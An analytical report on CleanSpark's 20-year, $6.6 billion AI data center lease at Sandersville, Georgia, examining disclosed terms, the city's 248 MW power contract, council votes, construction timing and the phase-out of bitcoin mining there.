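# CleanSpark's data center campus in Sandersville, Georgia, and its $6.6 billion lease

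## What CleanSpark agreed in July 2026

CleanSpark is a Nasdaq-listed bitcoin mining company from Nevada that is becoming a data center developer and landlord. Bitcoin miners fill buildings with specialised computers that compete to process bitcoin transactions, and the winners earn new coins. This takes enormous amounts of electricity, so a large miner holds land with high-capacity connections to the power grid. One of CleanSpark's sites is in Sandersville, Georgia, where it began operating in 2022.

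On 14 July 2026 CleanSpark (2026) announced that it had leased its Sandersville campus for 20 years to a large technology company, which it did not name. It expects about $6.6 billion in rent, or up to $11.6 billion if the tenant uses both of its five-year extension options. In an update on 5 August, CleanSpark (2026) called the agreement its "first HPC data center lease" (HPC is high-performance computing, which includes artificial intelligence) and stressed that it had signed directly with the tenant, not with a cloud company that would sublet the space. CleanSpark's shares rose by as much as 22% on the day of the announcement before the gain narrowed to 9.2%, according to *CleanSpark To Get Up To $11.6bn from AI Data Centre Deal*.

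### What the tenant gets

The lease is measured in megawatts (MW) of power. A megawatt is a million watts, roughly the average draw of 800 American homes. On the 6 August earnings call, management said that the lease covers the entire campus, which has nearly 250 MW of gross capacity and 175 MW of critical IT load (CleanSpark, *Q3FY26 Financial Results Transcript*, 2026). Gross capacity is all the power the site can draw from the grid, and critical IT load is the part available to the tenant's computers. The other 75 MW or so runs the cooling and the rest of the building, and covers losses and any reserve. Data center landlords normally price by critical IT load, so 175 MW is the figure to compare with the rent. Using 250 MW instead would understate the price per megawatt by about 30%.

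CleanSpark expects to begin delivering data halls in the fourth quarter of 2027. Each hall is a room of computers with its own power and cooling, which the landlord hands over whole.

The lease is triple-net, meaning that the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. This leaves CleanSpark with few running costs, which is why the average net operating income (NOI) it gave in July, about $330 million a year, is nearly 100% of the rent. NOI is rent minus the landlord's costs of running the property. Profit is what remains after also subtracting interest on the construction debt, tax and depreciation, and interest is a large expense for a landlord that borrows heavily to build.

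CleanSpark describes its unnamed tenant as "high-investment-grade". Rating agencies grade companies by how likely they are to repay their debts, and investment grade begins at BBB-minus on S&P's scale. "High" implies a rating well above that minimum, but the phrase has no official cut-off, and nobody outside the deal can look up the rating without knowing the tenant's name.

The July announcement also included a letter of intent with the same tenant for CleanSpark's land in Texas, 271 acres at Sealy and 447 at Brazoria, with up to 885 MW of "secured and planned" power. A letter of intent records that two parties mean to negotiate and normally doesn't commit either of them to a deal. This one included exclusivity, which kept CleanSpark from offering the sites to anyone else for a time. CleanSpark presented Sandersville as the start of a much larger relationship, and some of the excitement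 in July was surely about Texas.

The exclusivity has since lapsed, which CFi.CN's *CleanSpark获66亿AI租赁 比特币挖矿后转型亮点* (2026), a Chinese financial news report of 25 November, attributes to changes in the regulatory environment. About 300 of the 885 MW had always depended on a possible expansion at Brazoria. CleanSpark is still talking to several possible tenants for the Texas sites, including the Sandersville tenant. So far, the July agreement has led only to the Georgia lease.

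### From bitcoin miner to landlord

In its annual results of November 2025, CleanSpark (2025) still used the trademark "America's Bitcoin Miner" and reported revenue of $766.3 million, about double the previous year's. In October 2025 it had already hired a former executive of Humain, a Saudi artificial intelligence company, to lead its data center expansion, and had begun reviewing its Georgia sites for conversion, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026). Blockspace's *Inside CleanSpark’s FY 2025 earnings call* reports that on the November call the chief executive, Matt Schultz, named an expansion at Sandersville and a newly bought Texas site as the first targets for AI.

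When CleanSpark released the next quarter's results, its finance chief, Gary Vecchiarelli, said in a statement that it was "no longer a single-track business". He said mining would supply the cash, and AI data centers would earn money from the same power over the long run. By July 2026 the company was calling itself a "market leading data center developer".

CleanSpark (2026) reported bitcoin mining as its only line of revenue for the quarter to 30 June 2026, at $138.0 million, down 30.5% from a year earlier. The direct costs of earning that revenue were $85.5 million. Depreciation, the accounting charge for machines and buildings as they wear out, was another $111.0 million across the company. Together, these costs exceeded revenue by about $58 million, before counting office staff pay or any write-downs of bitcoin. Twenty years of rent from a strong tenant would look very good to a company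 in that position. CleanSpark came to the negotiation with a weak core business, although the scarcity of sites like Sandersville worked in its favor.

### Why a bitcoin mine can attract such a tenant

On the August call, management said, "The constraint is not chips, and it is not capital." By its account, the scarce resource is land that can hold an AI campus and already has a large, live grid connection. A developer starting with an empty field must apply to the utility, wait while engineers study what the grid can carry, and then wait again for a substation and transformers. For a load of this size, that can take years. A working mine has already completed this process, so a tenant who leases the site avoids that wait.

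CleanSpark has an interest in saying that power is scarce, so its claim is weak evidence by itself. The amounts other tenants have agreed to pay are better evidence. In May 2026 Hut 8, another bitcoin miner moving into data centers, leased out a planned Texas facility for at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). That tenant was also an unnamed "high-investment-grade company", and its extension options could take the total to $25.1 billion. The same month, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein cited more than $90 billion of AI data center deals and named CleanSpark among the miners likely to benefit, The Block reported. These figures are announced totals, not rent received. Still, companies with the money to build almost anywhere keep signing with bitcoin miners, which suggests that grid power is hard to get.

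In the July announcement, Schultz claimed a "second-mover advantage" from building up land and power while the market matured, then signing on better terms. Hut 8's lease shows that CleanSpark was not early, but the company has not disclosed the details needed to judge whether its terms are better.

Land and power are also most of what a mine has to offer. Mining machines put up with heat, dust and interruptions. If the electricity fails, the miner loses some income and starts again when it returns, and the machines need only a modest internet connection. Miners therefore get by with sheds or metal containers and a lot of fans. An AI tenant needs much more:

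- buildings strong enough for dense, heavy racks of computers
- cooling systems, often liquid ones, that can carry away the heat of tightly packed chips
- batteries and generators, so that the computers keep running when the grid does not
- fibre-optic lines with plenty of capacity, preferably along more than one route

CleanSpark gave no inventory of these for Sandersville in the July announcement, so it is unclear how much of the existing mine the project can reuse, though the costs suggest very little. In spring 2026 Vecchiarelli put CleanSpark's total spending at the site at about $200 million, including mining machines, according to Barchart's *cleanspark q2 earnings call highlights*. In July the company estimated landlord project costs, which cover the building and its power and cooling equipment but not the tenant's computers, at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of critical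 IT load, or $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion for 175 MW. The whole mine therefore cost about a tenth of what the data center should cost. The project is closer to a new building on a plot with a very good power supply than to the "converting" of mines that people in the industry talk about.

The Sandersville lease covers the whole campus, but CleanSpark gave no date in July for the miners to leave. On the same spring call, Vecchiarelli and Schultz described possible models for combining mining with data centers. Vecchiarelli said mobile mining units could earn money from a site's power while a data center is being built, and Schultz added that mining could use spare capacity whenever a finished data center runs below its peak.

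### Where the project stood in late November 2026

Vecchiarelli said in the spring that new work at Sandersville was limited to clearing trees and moving earth, at a cost of "millions, not tens of millions of dollars", because the company wanted a signed lease first. By 6 August, after signing the lease, CleanSpark had set aside its own expected share of the project's cost, and had ordered and prepaid for the equipment with the longest delivery times. On 18 September CleanSpark (2026) announced the pricing of $2.276 billion of senior secured notes, which are bonds with first claim on pledged assets if the borrower defaults.

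CleanSpark (2026) published its results for the fiscal year to 30 September on 24 November. Baird (2026) reported in *Bitcoin miner CleanSpark swings to $987 million annual loss* that the Georgia development was fully funded by then. CFi.CN added that construction had begun and that the first data hall was due in the fourth quarter of 2027. A dated bond sale supports the funding claim. The construction claim is consistent with the prepaid equipment but has weaker support, because CFi.CN gave neither a start date nor any measure of progress.

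No rent is due yet, because a data center landlord normally starts collecting once the tenant can use the space, and the first hall is about a year away. Until then CleanSpark depends on mining and its savings, neither of which is in great shape. Revenue for the year fell 25% to $577 million, according to CoinLab's *CleanSpark posts $987M annual loss, may sell BTC above output* (2026). The net loss was $987.1 million, but CFi.CN attributes about two-thirds of it to a markdown in the value of the company's bitcoin, which didn't use up cash.

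CleanSpark ended September with $204.8 million in cash and 13,530 bitcoin, some of them pledged to lenders. The bitcoin were worth about $1.1 billion at the price then, near $83,600. By 24 November the price had dropped to $59,771, according to Basis Desk's *CleanSpark Reports Fiscal 2026 Annual Results* (2026), an AI-written news item, which would make the same holdings worth about $809 million. The later figure is a better guide to how much of a cost overrun at Sandersville the bitcoin could cover. CleanSpark has also begun to reduce its holdings. It mined 1,708 bitcoin in the last quarter of its fiscal year and sold 2,102, and Vecchiarelli said on the November call that it may keep selling slightly more than it produces to pay for growth.

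### What is public and what CleanSpark withholds

Nearly everything that outsiders know about the lease comes from CleanSpark itself, and press coverage mostly repeats it. These are the main documents:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What CleanSpark disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | CleanSpark, lease announcement | Length, both totals, critical IT load, average NOI, cost per megawatt, Texas letter of intent, risks |
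| 5 August | CleanSpark, monthly operations update | That this is its first data center lease, signed directly with the tenant |
| 6 August | CleanSpark, quarterly results | Own share of the funding in place, equipment prepaid |
| 6 August | CleanSpark, transcript of the earnings call | Gross capacity, coverage of the entire campus |
| 18 September | CleanSpark, pricing of the notes | Amount borrowed and type of debt |
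| 24 November | CleanSpark, annual results | Financial position at the end of September |

The July announcement is the source for most of the commercial terms, and CleanSpark left a good deal out of it:

- the tenant's name and credit rating
- the rent in the first year
- the annual escalator, which is the fixed yearly increase in the rent
- the rent that would apply in the extension years
- the milestones CleanSpark has to meet, and how late it can be before the tenant may cut the rent or end the lease
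- the outside firm on which, by its own list of risks, it depends to develop the project

It is also unclear which company signed as landlord. CleanSpark's law firm advised "an affiliate of CleanSpark, Inc.", not the listed parent, according to Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*. Landlords often set up a separate company for each property, but the arrangement affects who owes what to whom if the project goes wrong.

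The figures that CleanSpark did give are mostly forecasts. It classed the contract value, the NOI and the project costs as forward-looking statements, a legal term for expectations that may not come true. CleanSpark submitted its annual results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as an exhibit to a Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events. Basis Desk noted that CleanSpark "furnished" the exhibit rather than "filed" it. Furnishing a document does not expose the company to one kind of investor lawsuit over misleading statements, although the general rules against fraud still apply.

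Reading the lease would settle most of the open questions. US companies generally have to file contracts that are material to their business. Because CleanSpark signed in the last quarter of its fiscal year, the first place to look is the exhibit list of its fiscal 2026 annual report on Form 10-K. Companies may black out terms that would help competitors, though, and CleanSpark would have most reason to black out the rent and the tenant's name.

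## Checking the site and its power supply

The land and the electricity are easier to check than the lease because others besides CleanSpark have records of them. CleanSpark buys its power from the city of Sandersville, whose council publishes its minutes. The minutes support the company's main claim, that the campus has about 250 MW. They also show that in October 2026 the council approved an "interruptible power agreement" with CleanSpark. The agreement needs explaining because a data center tenant normally expects power at every hour of the year.

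### How the site grew

Sandersville is in Washington County in central Georgia, roughly midway between Macon and Augusta. Jayson Johnston of the Development Authority of Washington County, a public body that tries to attract employers, described the history of bitcoin mining there at a council meeting on 20 July, according to the minutes in the City of Sandersville's *City Council Meeting Agenda* (2026). The first company began on one acre of the town's industrial park and added another ten in 2020. CleanSpark bought the operation in October 2022 from Mawson Infrastructure Group, another bitcoin miner, according to Data Center Map's *CleanSpark Sandersville*.

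In 2023 CleanSpark began a large expansion. A local television report, *In Sandersville, the Local Bitcoin Mine Is Expanding* (Montalto, 2023), put the site's power at 250 MW, compared with 25 MW for the rest of the town, which has 6,000 people. The expansion had its own substation, which uses transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. By May 2024 the company had finished building a 150 MW expansion and switched on the first 100 MW, according to its web page *Sandersville, Georgia*. The site is air-cooled, and some of its buildings are longer than three football fields.

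CleanSpark wrote on the same page that the site had room to almost triple in size when the company bought it. If adding 150 MW almost triples the mine, the original had a little over 75 MW and the enlarged one has somewhat over 225 MW. This rough check is consistent with a total near 250 MW.

### The 122 acres

CleanSpark wanted more land for the data center than the mine occupies. Johnston told the council that the Development Authority held 122 acres in a separate area called Industrial Park West, that CleanSpark had asked to buy them, and that negotiations had started in 2025. He also said CleanSpark would pay the whole cost of "moving to the new site". This suggests that the tenant's building will stand on the new parcel, which would explain why the project costs so much more than the mine did.

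The date of the sale is unclear. Johnston spoke on 20 July as if the authority still held the land. On 17 August the city manager, Kandice Hartley, told the council that CleanSpark had already bought it. If both were right, the sale closed after CleanSpark signed the lease on 14 July. That order is not necessarily reckless, since a developer can secure the right to buy land long before paying for it. The county's deed records would give the date.

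Council member Mayme Dennis thought 122 acres was too large and worried that CleanSpark would bring in more data centers. She wanted the city's electricity contract to limit the acreage. Keith Porterfield, a lawyer from Cook and Associates who was explaining the contract to the council, replied that CleanSpark could not exceed the 248 MW it already had.

His answer makes sense, because a data center can't run without power. It also matters to anyone valuing the company, because CleanSpark would need more electricity before it could use the spare land for a second lease. At the July meeting, Johnston said there was no agreement for more power.

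### Planned, contracted and flowing power

When companies in this business quote megawatts, they may mean planned, contracted or flowing power. Planned power is what a company hopes to get, contracted power is what a utility has agreed to deliver, and flowing power is what the equipment on the site is drawing. CleanSpark's 885 MW in Texas was a mix of "secured and planned" power. The company makes a stronger claim about Sandersville, and on its August earnings call it emphasized the value of land with a live grid connection.

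The contracted amount of power is the best-supported figure. Porterfield, on the seller's side, put it at 248 MW, within 1% of CleanSpark's "nearly 250". He gave that number while reviewing the contract section by section, so it is better evidence than a press release, though the contract itself would be better still. Nothing suggests that the 175 MW for the tenant's computers depends on a future increase in supply.

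The evidence that CleanSpark is drawing all of this power is weaker. In May 2024 the original mine plus the first 100 MW of the expansion would have come to between 175 and 200 MW. CleanSpark may well have added the last 50 MW or so in the two years since. But the phrase in the minutes, "the 248 MW they have now", could equally mean what the company is entitled to draw or what it actually draws. The city's electricity bills to the company would settle this. The city's accounts, which an auditor presented to the council fund by fund in July, might also settle it, because a customer with ten times the demand of the rest of the town should show up clearly in them.

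The mine already has power, but the new building does not yet. The city attorney, Keenan Howard, told the council that CleanSpark would pay for all the new infrastructure, so some evidently still has to be built, probably including power lines and transformers to serve the 122 acres. Because of the 248 MW ceiling, the new building will also have to take over power that the miners now use. CleanSpark has still skipped the slowest step, which is getting a utility to agree to a load of this size.

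### The contract with the city

CleanSpark buys electricity from Sandersville's own electric department under a service contract. A second amendment to that contract was on the city council's agenda for 15 June 2026, but the minutes of that meeting contain no vote on it. The council passed it on 17 August by three votes to two, with Dennis and Deborah Brown against.

CleanSpark therefore signed a 20-year lease while the amendment was still pending, and one more opposing vote would have blocked the amendment. The harm to the project would have depended on what the amendment changed. Porterfield's remark implies that it didn't raise the ceiling. It may have extended service to the new land or settled who pays for the equipment. In its July announcement of the lease, CleanSpark listed "electrical power availability to complete the Sandersville data center project" among the risks. Companies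 include almost anything in such lists, but in July this risk was tied to a particular vote on a particular date.

Sandersville itself uses only 25 MW, so the city must get most of the 248 MW for the campus from elsewhere. The most likely source is MEAG Power, the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia, which supplies wholesale electricity to city-owned utilities. CivicIQ, a website that summarises public contracts, lists a power contract between MEAG and a "City Customer" in Sandersville that took effect on 1 January 2026. The link to CleanSpark is only an inference, because the summary does not name the company and CivicIQ files the contract under the city's housing authority, which would be an unusual buyer of bulk power.

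The minutes omit the two most important terms of the city's power contract, its price and its length. CleanSpark said in July that the tenant's project suited Sandersville partly because the power there was "reliable, low-cost", but it didn't give a rate. The lease runs for 20 years, or 30 with both extensions. If the power contract ends sooner, the campus would have to renegotiate its power supply with a single seller. The August agenda lists the contract amendment as Attachment H, so a reader could ask the city clerk for it and the original contract.

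### From 250 megawatts to 175

Against the 248 MW ceiling, the tenant's 175 MW leaves a margin of 73 MW for cooling, losses and reserve.

Engineers compare data centers by power usage effectiveness, the total power a building draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. The contract would allow a ratio of at most 248 MW to 175 MW, or about 1.42, so the building could use up to 42 watts on everything else for every 100 watts of computing. A new building should need less. At 25% overhead, which is plausible for a modern design, the campus would draw about 219 MW and have 29 MW to spare.

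Some of that spare power is needed for cooling and electrical losses. CleanSpark has to size the system for the hottest afternoon of a Georgia summer, when cooling uses the most power. Transformers and batteries also lose a little of the power that passes through them. Allowing for all this, 175 MW of critical IT load looks achievable within the contract, so CleanSpark does not seem to have promised the tenant more than the site can supply.

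Megawatts measure the rate at which a site uses electricity. Multiplying that rate by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the site's annual use, which for a site like this is measured in terawatt-hours. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill.

| Case | Constant draw | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers alone, at full load | 175 MW | 1.53 terawatt-hours |
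| Computers plus 25% overhead (assumed) | 219 MW | 1.92 terawatt-hours |
| The ceiling Porterfield gave | 248 MW | 2.17 terawatt-hours |
| CleanSpark's rounded gross capacity | 250 MW | 2.19 terawatt-hours |

Every row is based on constant full load, so actual use should be lower. If the town drew its 25 MW all year, it would use 0.22 terawatt-hours. The tenant's computers alone could use seven times as much.

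A difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes the annual cost of electricity by about $15 million for the computers alone, or about $19 million with the assumed overhead. Whoever pays the bill, "low-cost" doesn't mean very much without a specific price.

### Can the city interrupt the supply?

Utilities sell power on firm or interruptible terms. Customers with firm power can expect delivery at all hours except in an emergency, while those with interruptible power agree to cut their use when the utility asks, usually in exchange for a lower price. Utilities tend to ask on very hot or very cold days, when demand is high and electricity costs the most.

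Bitcoin miners are close to ideal customers for this because they can switch off in minutes at little cost. Schultz, the chief executive, said in Parameter's *Bitcoin Miner CleanSpark Beats Microsoft in AI Data Center Deal* that after Hurricane Helene damaged a substation in Georgia, the company shut down its machines and a hospital's lights came back within an hour. He described this as redirecting energy to the grid, though more precisely, a mine that switches off leaves its power for others to use. The principle is sound, but this account of the hospital comes from CleanSpark itself.

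An AI data center is a much worse candidate for shutting down when the grid is short of power. Parameter put the uptime in many contracts at 99.99999%, which allows about three seconds of downtime a year. That figure seems extreme, but even 99.99% allows only 53 minutes. Batteries can run the computers for the first few minutes of a power cut, and generators can then take over, but landlords buy this equipment for rare emergencies. Using it during every grid shortage would burn a great deal of diesel or gas, and air-quality permits generally limit how long backup generators may run outside emergencies. Some AI work, such as training a model, can stop and resume, so a tenant could in principle accept interruptions in return for a discount. CleanSpark said only that its tenant will install "production-grade infrastructure" for "a range of computing workloads", which suggests that the tenant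 doesn't plan to shut down during summer shortages.

On 5 October, the Sandersville city council unanimously approved an interruptible power agreement between the city and CleanSpark. The two members who had opposed the contract amendment in August also voted for the agreement, and one of them, Deborah Brown, made the motion. The city's minutes do not include the agreement's terms.

The MEAG contract on CivicIQ runs for 12 months and sets out procedures and penalties for interrupting customers' power, to hold down the cost of bulk electricity at peak times. Either side can end it after the first year. If the city is passing a similar arrangement on to CleanSpark, the October vote may have prepared the next year's version. An agreement for 2027 would apply almost entirely to the miners and have little effect on the tenant, because the first data hall is not due until the fourth quarter.

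This is a guess based on dates and a secondhand summary. The agreement might instead cover the whole 248 MW and continue after the tenant moves in, in which case CleanSpark would need either firm power for the data center or enough backup to run through every interruption. The details to check in the agreement, which is Attachment E to the October agenda, are how many megawatts it covers, how many hours a year the city can interrupt power, how much warning the city must give, and when the agreement ends.

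Even on the comfortable reading, the conversion would mean the city sells mostly firm power instead of power it can interrupt. Schultz has argued that combining a mine with a data center gives the utility a flexible load, because the miners can switch off while the tenant keeps running. At Sandersville, little of the mine may remain. With the 25% overhead assumed above, a full data center would leave about 29 MW under the ceiling for miners, compared with up to 248 MW today. The city would lose most of a very large customer's ability to cut its demand on the worst days, and would have to find firm power instead, which normally costs more. If the site's electricity is cheap because the miners are willing to switch off, the price they pay is a poor guide to what the tenant's power would cost.

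### The town's side

The city has supported the project, though not unanimously. In CleanSpark's announcement of the lease, Mayor Jimmy Andrews called the company "a pillar of the Sandersville community" and credited it with stable jobs and tax revenue, but gave no figures for either. CleanSpark buys its electricity from the city and is probably the electric department's largest customer.

Before the lease became public, the council unanimously approved a zoning ordinance regulating bitcoin mining and data centers, first on 4 May and then on second reading on 18 May. Nobody commented at the public hearing. The ordinance amends the city's table of permitted uses, which sets out what owners may do with land in each zone. Its text should show whether a data center is allowed on the 122 acres outright or only with special permission.

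Residents came to the meeting on 20 July, six days after CleanSpark announced the lease. Anne Boyd gave the council a letter asking for information and transparency about the data center. She thanked Johnston for his presentation and said she wished the public had heard it earlier. Another resident asked questions about CleanSpark, and a third expressed concern. The opposition was mild for a data center dispute, and it was as much about secrecy as about the project. CleanSpark is still withholding the tenant's name, so complaints about secrecy are likely to continue.

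Johnston tried to reassure people about noise and water. He said a past noise reading had found CleanSpark quieter than neighboring industries. His agency was selling the company land, or had just sold it, so he was not neutral. The reading was also taken at the mine, and the new building will have different cooling equipment and probably many generators. It would be better to measure the noise again once the first hall is running.

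He said CleanSpark would use a closed-loop cooling system, in which the same water circulates through pipes and carries heat away from the computers. This can greatly reduce water use, depending on how the loop gets rid of the heat. Designs that use fans and dry radiators consume almost no water, while those that evaporate water can consume a lot. Dry cooling generally takes more electricity in hot weather, so a design that draws less water from the town's wells would use up more of the 73 MW margin. In August the city's water director reported that the screen of one well was 60 to 80% blocked, though the minutes do not connect this to CleanSpark.

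The clearest local benefit in the minutes is property tax. Johnston pointed out that selling the 122 acres puts them on the tax digest, the list of taxable property. The amount of tax will depend on the value of the finished building and any relief that CleanSpark negotiates. Georgia's development authorities often arrange temporary tax reductions for large projects, so the terms of the land sale are the first thing to check. The council's agenda for 2 November also includes an agreement between the city, the county, the school district and the Development Authority. The agenda doesn't state the agreement's subject, which may be unrelated to CleanSpark, but a campus of this size would matter to the tax income of all three local governments, so the agreement is also worth requesting.

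CleanSpark would presumably need the council to pass another amendment if it wanted more than 248 MW for its new land. The council passed the last amendment by a single vote.

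## Checking the construction plan and delivery dates

CleanSpark has the power for its Sandersville data center but still needs a building. It expects the first data hall to be ready for service in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the campus to reach full capacity in early 2028, according to Quartr's *CleanSpark (CLSK) Investor update summary* (2026). This schedule is fast but probably not unrealistic, because CleanSpark began preparing the land before it signed the lease, and its builder has worked for the tenant before. However, this is CleanSpark's first data center lease, and nearly all the evidence of progress comes from the company.

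### How much time the schedule allows

On the spring earnings call Harry Sudock, CleanSpark's chief business officer, gave 14 to 18 months as a conservative estimate of the time from signing a lease to delivery, Barchart reported. He said it would vary with the size of the project and the timing of the first and last halls. Counting from the July announcement, the dates compare as follows:

| Date | Event | Months after 14 July 2026 |
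|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2027 | Short end of Sudock's estimate | 14 |
| 1 October 2027 | Start of the target quarter for the first hall | 14.5 |
| 31 December 2027 | End of that quarter | 17.5 |
| 14 January 2028 | Long end of Sudock's estimate | 18 |
| 31 March 2028 | Last halls, if "early 2028" means the first quarter | 20.5 |

The first hall fits the estimate. The last halls could take up to two and a half months longer, perhaps because 175 MW is a large project or because CleanSpark has allowed extra time in its schedule.

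A target that covers a whole quarter can also hide small delays. If CleanSpark privately planned to hand over the first hall in early October, the handover could slip by more than two months and still meet the target. When CleanSpark published its annual results on 24 November 2026, it had between 10 and 13 months left to deliver the hall.

### From cleared land to a finished hall

**Site preparation.** The data center will stand on the 122 acres near the mine. Schultz said on the spring call that CleanSpark closed the purchase in January 2026. His date is probably more reliable than the conflicting accounts in the council minutes, because he was describing his own company's purchase. By August, workers had been preparing the site for months, according to StatementDog's transcript of the August earnings call, *CleanSpark, Inc. (CLSK) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. This head start is one of the better reasons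 to believe the schedule, because bad weather can delay earthworks and nothing else can go up until they are done.

A tenant of this kind gives the landlord a "basis of design", a document that specifies how much power each rack of computers gets, how the cooling works, and how many backup systems there are. Schultz said in the spring that CleanSpark already understood the prospective tenant's basis of design and was negotiating the contracts in parallel, so the engineers did not have to start from nothing in July. AI hardware changes quickly, though, and a tenant that switches to hotter or heavier racks in 2027 could force the builder to rework the cooling or the floors. It is unclear who would pay for that or whether the deadline would move.

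**Equipment orders.** Large transformers, generators, switchgear (the equipment that routes and cuts off electricity) and chillers can take a year or more to arrive. CleanSpark reported in its August results that it had "ordered and pre-paid all long-lead items" needed to meet the ready-for-service date. This is good news, but the equipment could still arrive late.

CleanSpark didn't disclose how much it had paid. It had $202.6 million in cash on 30 June and could borrow another $400 million against its bitcoin, while the whole project should cost $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion. Mechanical and electrical equipment usually accounts for much of such a budget. CleanSpark had not yet sold its notes in August, so "pre-paid" may well mean deposits rather than the full price. A deposit normally helps the schedule by reserving a place in the factory's queue, but the equipment could still arrive late.

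It is also unclear how many halls the orders cover. On the call, Schultz mentioned the prepaid equipment in the same sentence as the first hall. If he meant only that hall, CleanSpark still had to order equipment for the others, and the early 2028 dates are less certain than the 2027 date.

CleanSpark has to provide the building's shell and its mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, but not the "white space", the rooms that will hold the tenant's computers. Schultz said the two sides had also agreed on some "TFO work" beyond the original lease, presumably tenant fit-out, which would mean finishing those rooms. Nobody on the call said whether the estimate of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt includes this work, or whether it has the same deadline.

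The start of construction that CFi.CN reported in November could mean anything from the first foundations to standing walls.

**The power connection.** CleanSpark is also responsible for running power from the existing substations to the new building. Schultz said the community had helped with the easements, which are rights to run lines across other people's land. He didn't say whether CleanSpark had obtained all of them or whether work on the line had started. The connection is a small part of the budget, but a hall can't complete its tests without grid power, so a missing easement could delay the whole building.

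**Testing.** Engineers usually test a data center in stages. They check equipment at the factory, inspect it after installation, start up each machine, and then run whole systems together. In the last stage, they fill the hall with load banks, which are large electric heaters that imitate computers, and cut the grid power to see whether the batteries and generators take over. Builders who are running late are tempted to shorten testing because it comes last. A careful tenant won't accept that, and if a test fails, the builder may have to go back and fix wiring or control software.

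Once a hall passes, the tenant takes it over and can install its computers. Schultz said that after CleanSpark turns over the keys, "we basically walk away". CleanSpark has not disclosed the number of halls or the size of the first one. Either a 10 MW or a 60 MW first hall would meet the target, but the smaller one would earn far less rent.

### A builder the tenant already knew

CleanSpark has not named its main contractor, but says the firm handles engineering, purchasing and construction management and acts as general contractor. The firm makes many of the mechanical, electrical, plumbing and cooling components in its own US factories. Schultz called it the tenant's preferred firm and said it had successfully completed work for the tenant before. CleanSpark selected the firm after being introduced to it.

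The contractor looks like a sensible choice for a company building its first AI data center. It should already know what the tenant checks before accepting a data hall and which designs have passed. It can also build parts of the power and cooling systems in a factory while other workers pour foundations in Georgia. Schultz has said factory-built components could greatly reduce the labor needed on site. That should help in Sandersville, a town of 6,000 where the project will have to bring in most of its electricians from elsewhere.

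The drawback is that CleanSpark depends heavily on one firm. A developer with separate suppliers can sometimes buy chillers from another maker if the first falls behind. Here the same company manages the design, makes many of the parts and installs them, so problems at its factory would quickly affect work at the site. Replacing the firm halfway through would be slow because another builder would have to work with components made to the first one's design. Some of the prepaid money has presumably gone to this firm, and CleanSpark might struggle to get it back if the firm failed.

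The contractor may also put the tenant's interests ahead of CleanSpark's. CleanSpark is probably a new customer, while the tenant is an established one that may well have other buildings under way. If the contractor ran short of switchgear, it might send what it had to whichever site the tenant considered most urgent. But the tenant also wants Sandersville finished, and a large customer can put more pressure on a contractor than CleanSpark could alone.

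Schultz called the firm a construction manager in one place and a "design builder" in another, which leaves the division of risk unclear. Under a construction management contract, the owner often signs with the suppliers and pays for most overruns. Under a fixed-price design-build contract, the contractor takes on more of that risk and usually pays damages if it finishes late. A fixed price and a guaranteed date would be worth more to CleanSpark than the contractor's familiarity with the tenant. If CleanSpark had secured them, it would have had good reason to tell investors in August, so it is slightly worrying that nobody mentioned them on the call.

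### Moving the power from the mine

CleanSpark can build the data center without disturbing the mine because they are on separate sites. Schultz said in the spring that all 250 MW at the mine were live, and in August that mining would continue "until the day of cutover", when the power moves to the data center.

The change will probably take months because the halls arrive in stages and the mine and the data center have to share 248 MW. If there are five halls of 35 MW each, and cooling and losses add the 25% assumed earlier, each full hall would draw about 44 MW. That would leave 204 MW for mining after the first handover and 29 MW after the last. CleanSpark will also have to reduce mining during the tests, since load banks use as much power as the computers they stand in for. It will therefore lose some mining income before it collects any rent on the hall under test.

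The miners are unlikely to keep even the last 29 MW, because the lease covers the whole campus and Schultz spoke of moving out of Sandersville "in a couple of years". Sudock also accepted on the August call that the community would lose some of its ability to interrupt the site's power. This makes it more likely that the October agreement is mainly about the miners.

CleanSpark hasn't said how much of its mining it will lose, but the loss can be estimated from the site's share of the company's power use or of its hash rate, the number of guesses per second its machines make in the competition for new bitcoin. In its July operating update, CleanSpark (2026) reported that its machines' power use had peaked at 808 MW. The company's total hash rate was 50 exahash, or 50 quintillion guesses, per second. Schultz gave a figure for Sandersville on the August call, but it appears in the transcript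 as "11x a hash", which is probably 11 exahash.

| Basis of the estimate | Sandersville | Whole company | Share | Bitcoin a month, at July's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 248 MW | 808 MW | 31% | 180 |
| Hash rate | 11 exahash (probable reading) | 50 exahash | 22% | 129 |

The estimates differ because 248 MW would support about 15 exahash if the Sandersville machines were as efficient as the company's average. Those machines may be older models, or the transcript may be wrong. Either way, CleanSpark is giving up between a fifth and a third of its mining.

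At the 24 November price of $59,771, that much bitcoin would bring in $7.7 million to $10.8 million a month. CleanSpark's 38% gross margin in the June quarter, when bitcoin was at about $72,000, implies direct costs of roughly $44,600 per coin. If Sandersville's costs are average, the mine would contribute only $2 million to $3 million a month before overheads and depreciation. The expected rent averages $27.5 million a month, though CleanSpark will have to pay interest out of that. Mining income is also likely to fall at about the time of the changeover, because the next halving, which will cut the new bitcoin paid to miners by half, should come in spring 2028. CleanSpark would therefore give up little by closing the mine compared with what it would earn in rent, provided that the data center opens.

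CleanSpark may be able to use some of the equipment elsewhere. Schultz said the company would move the mining machines and their "immersion cooled pods", containers that hold the machines in tanks of cooling fluid, to sites where power is available before a data center is ready. The machines are easy to truck away, but the plan for the pods is more doubtful. CleanSpark's own web page describes Sandersville as air-cooled, so the pods can hold at most part of the mine.

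The Texas sites are an obvious destination for the machines. CFi.CN reported that the sites' power facilities should start up between mid-2027 and 2028, which overlaps with the move. But Texas regulators have been reviewing data center grid connections, and a delay could leave the machines in storage while newer models outperform them.

### What Cipher's schedule can tell us

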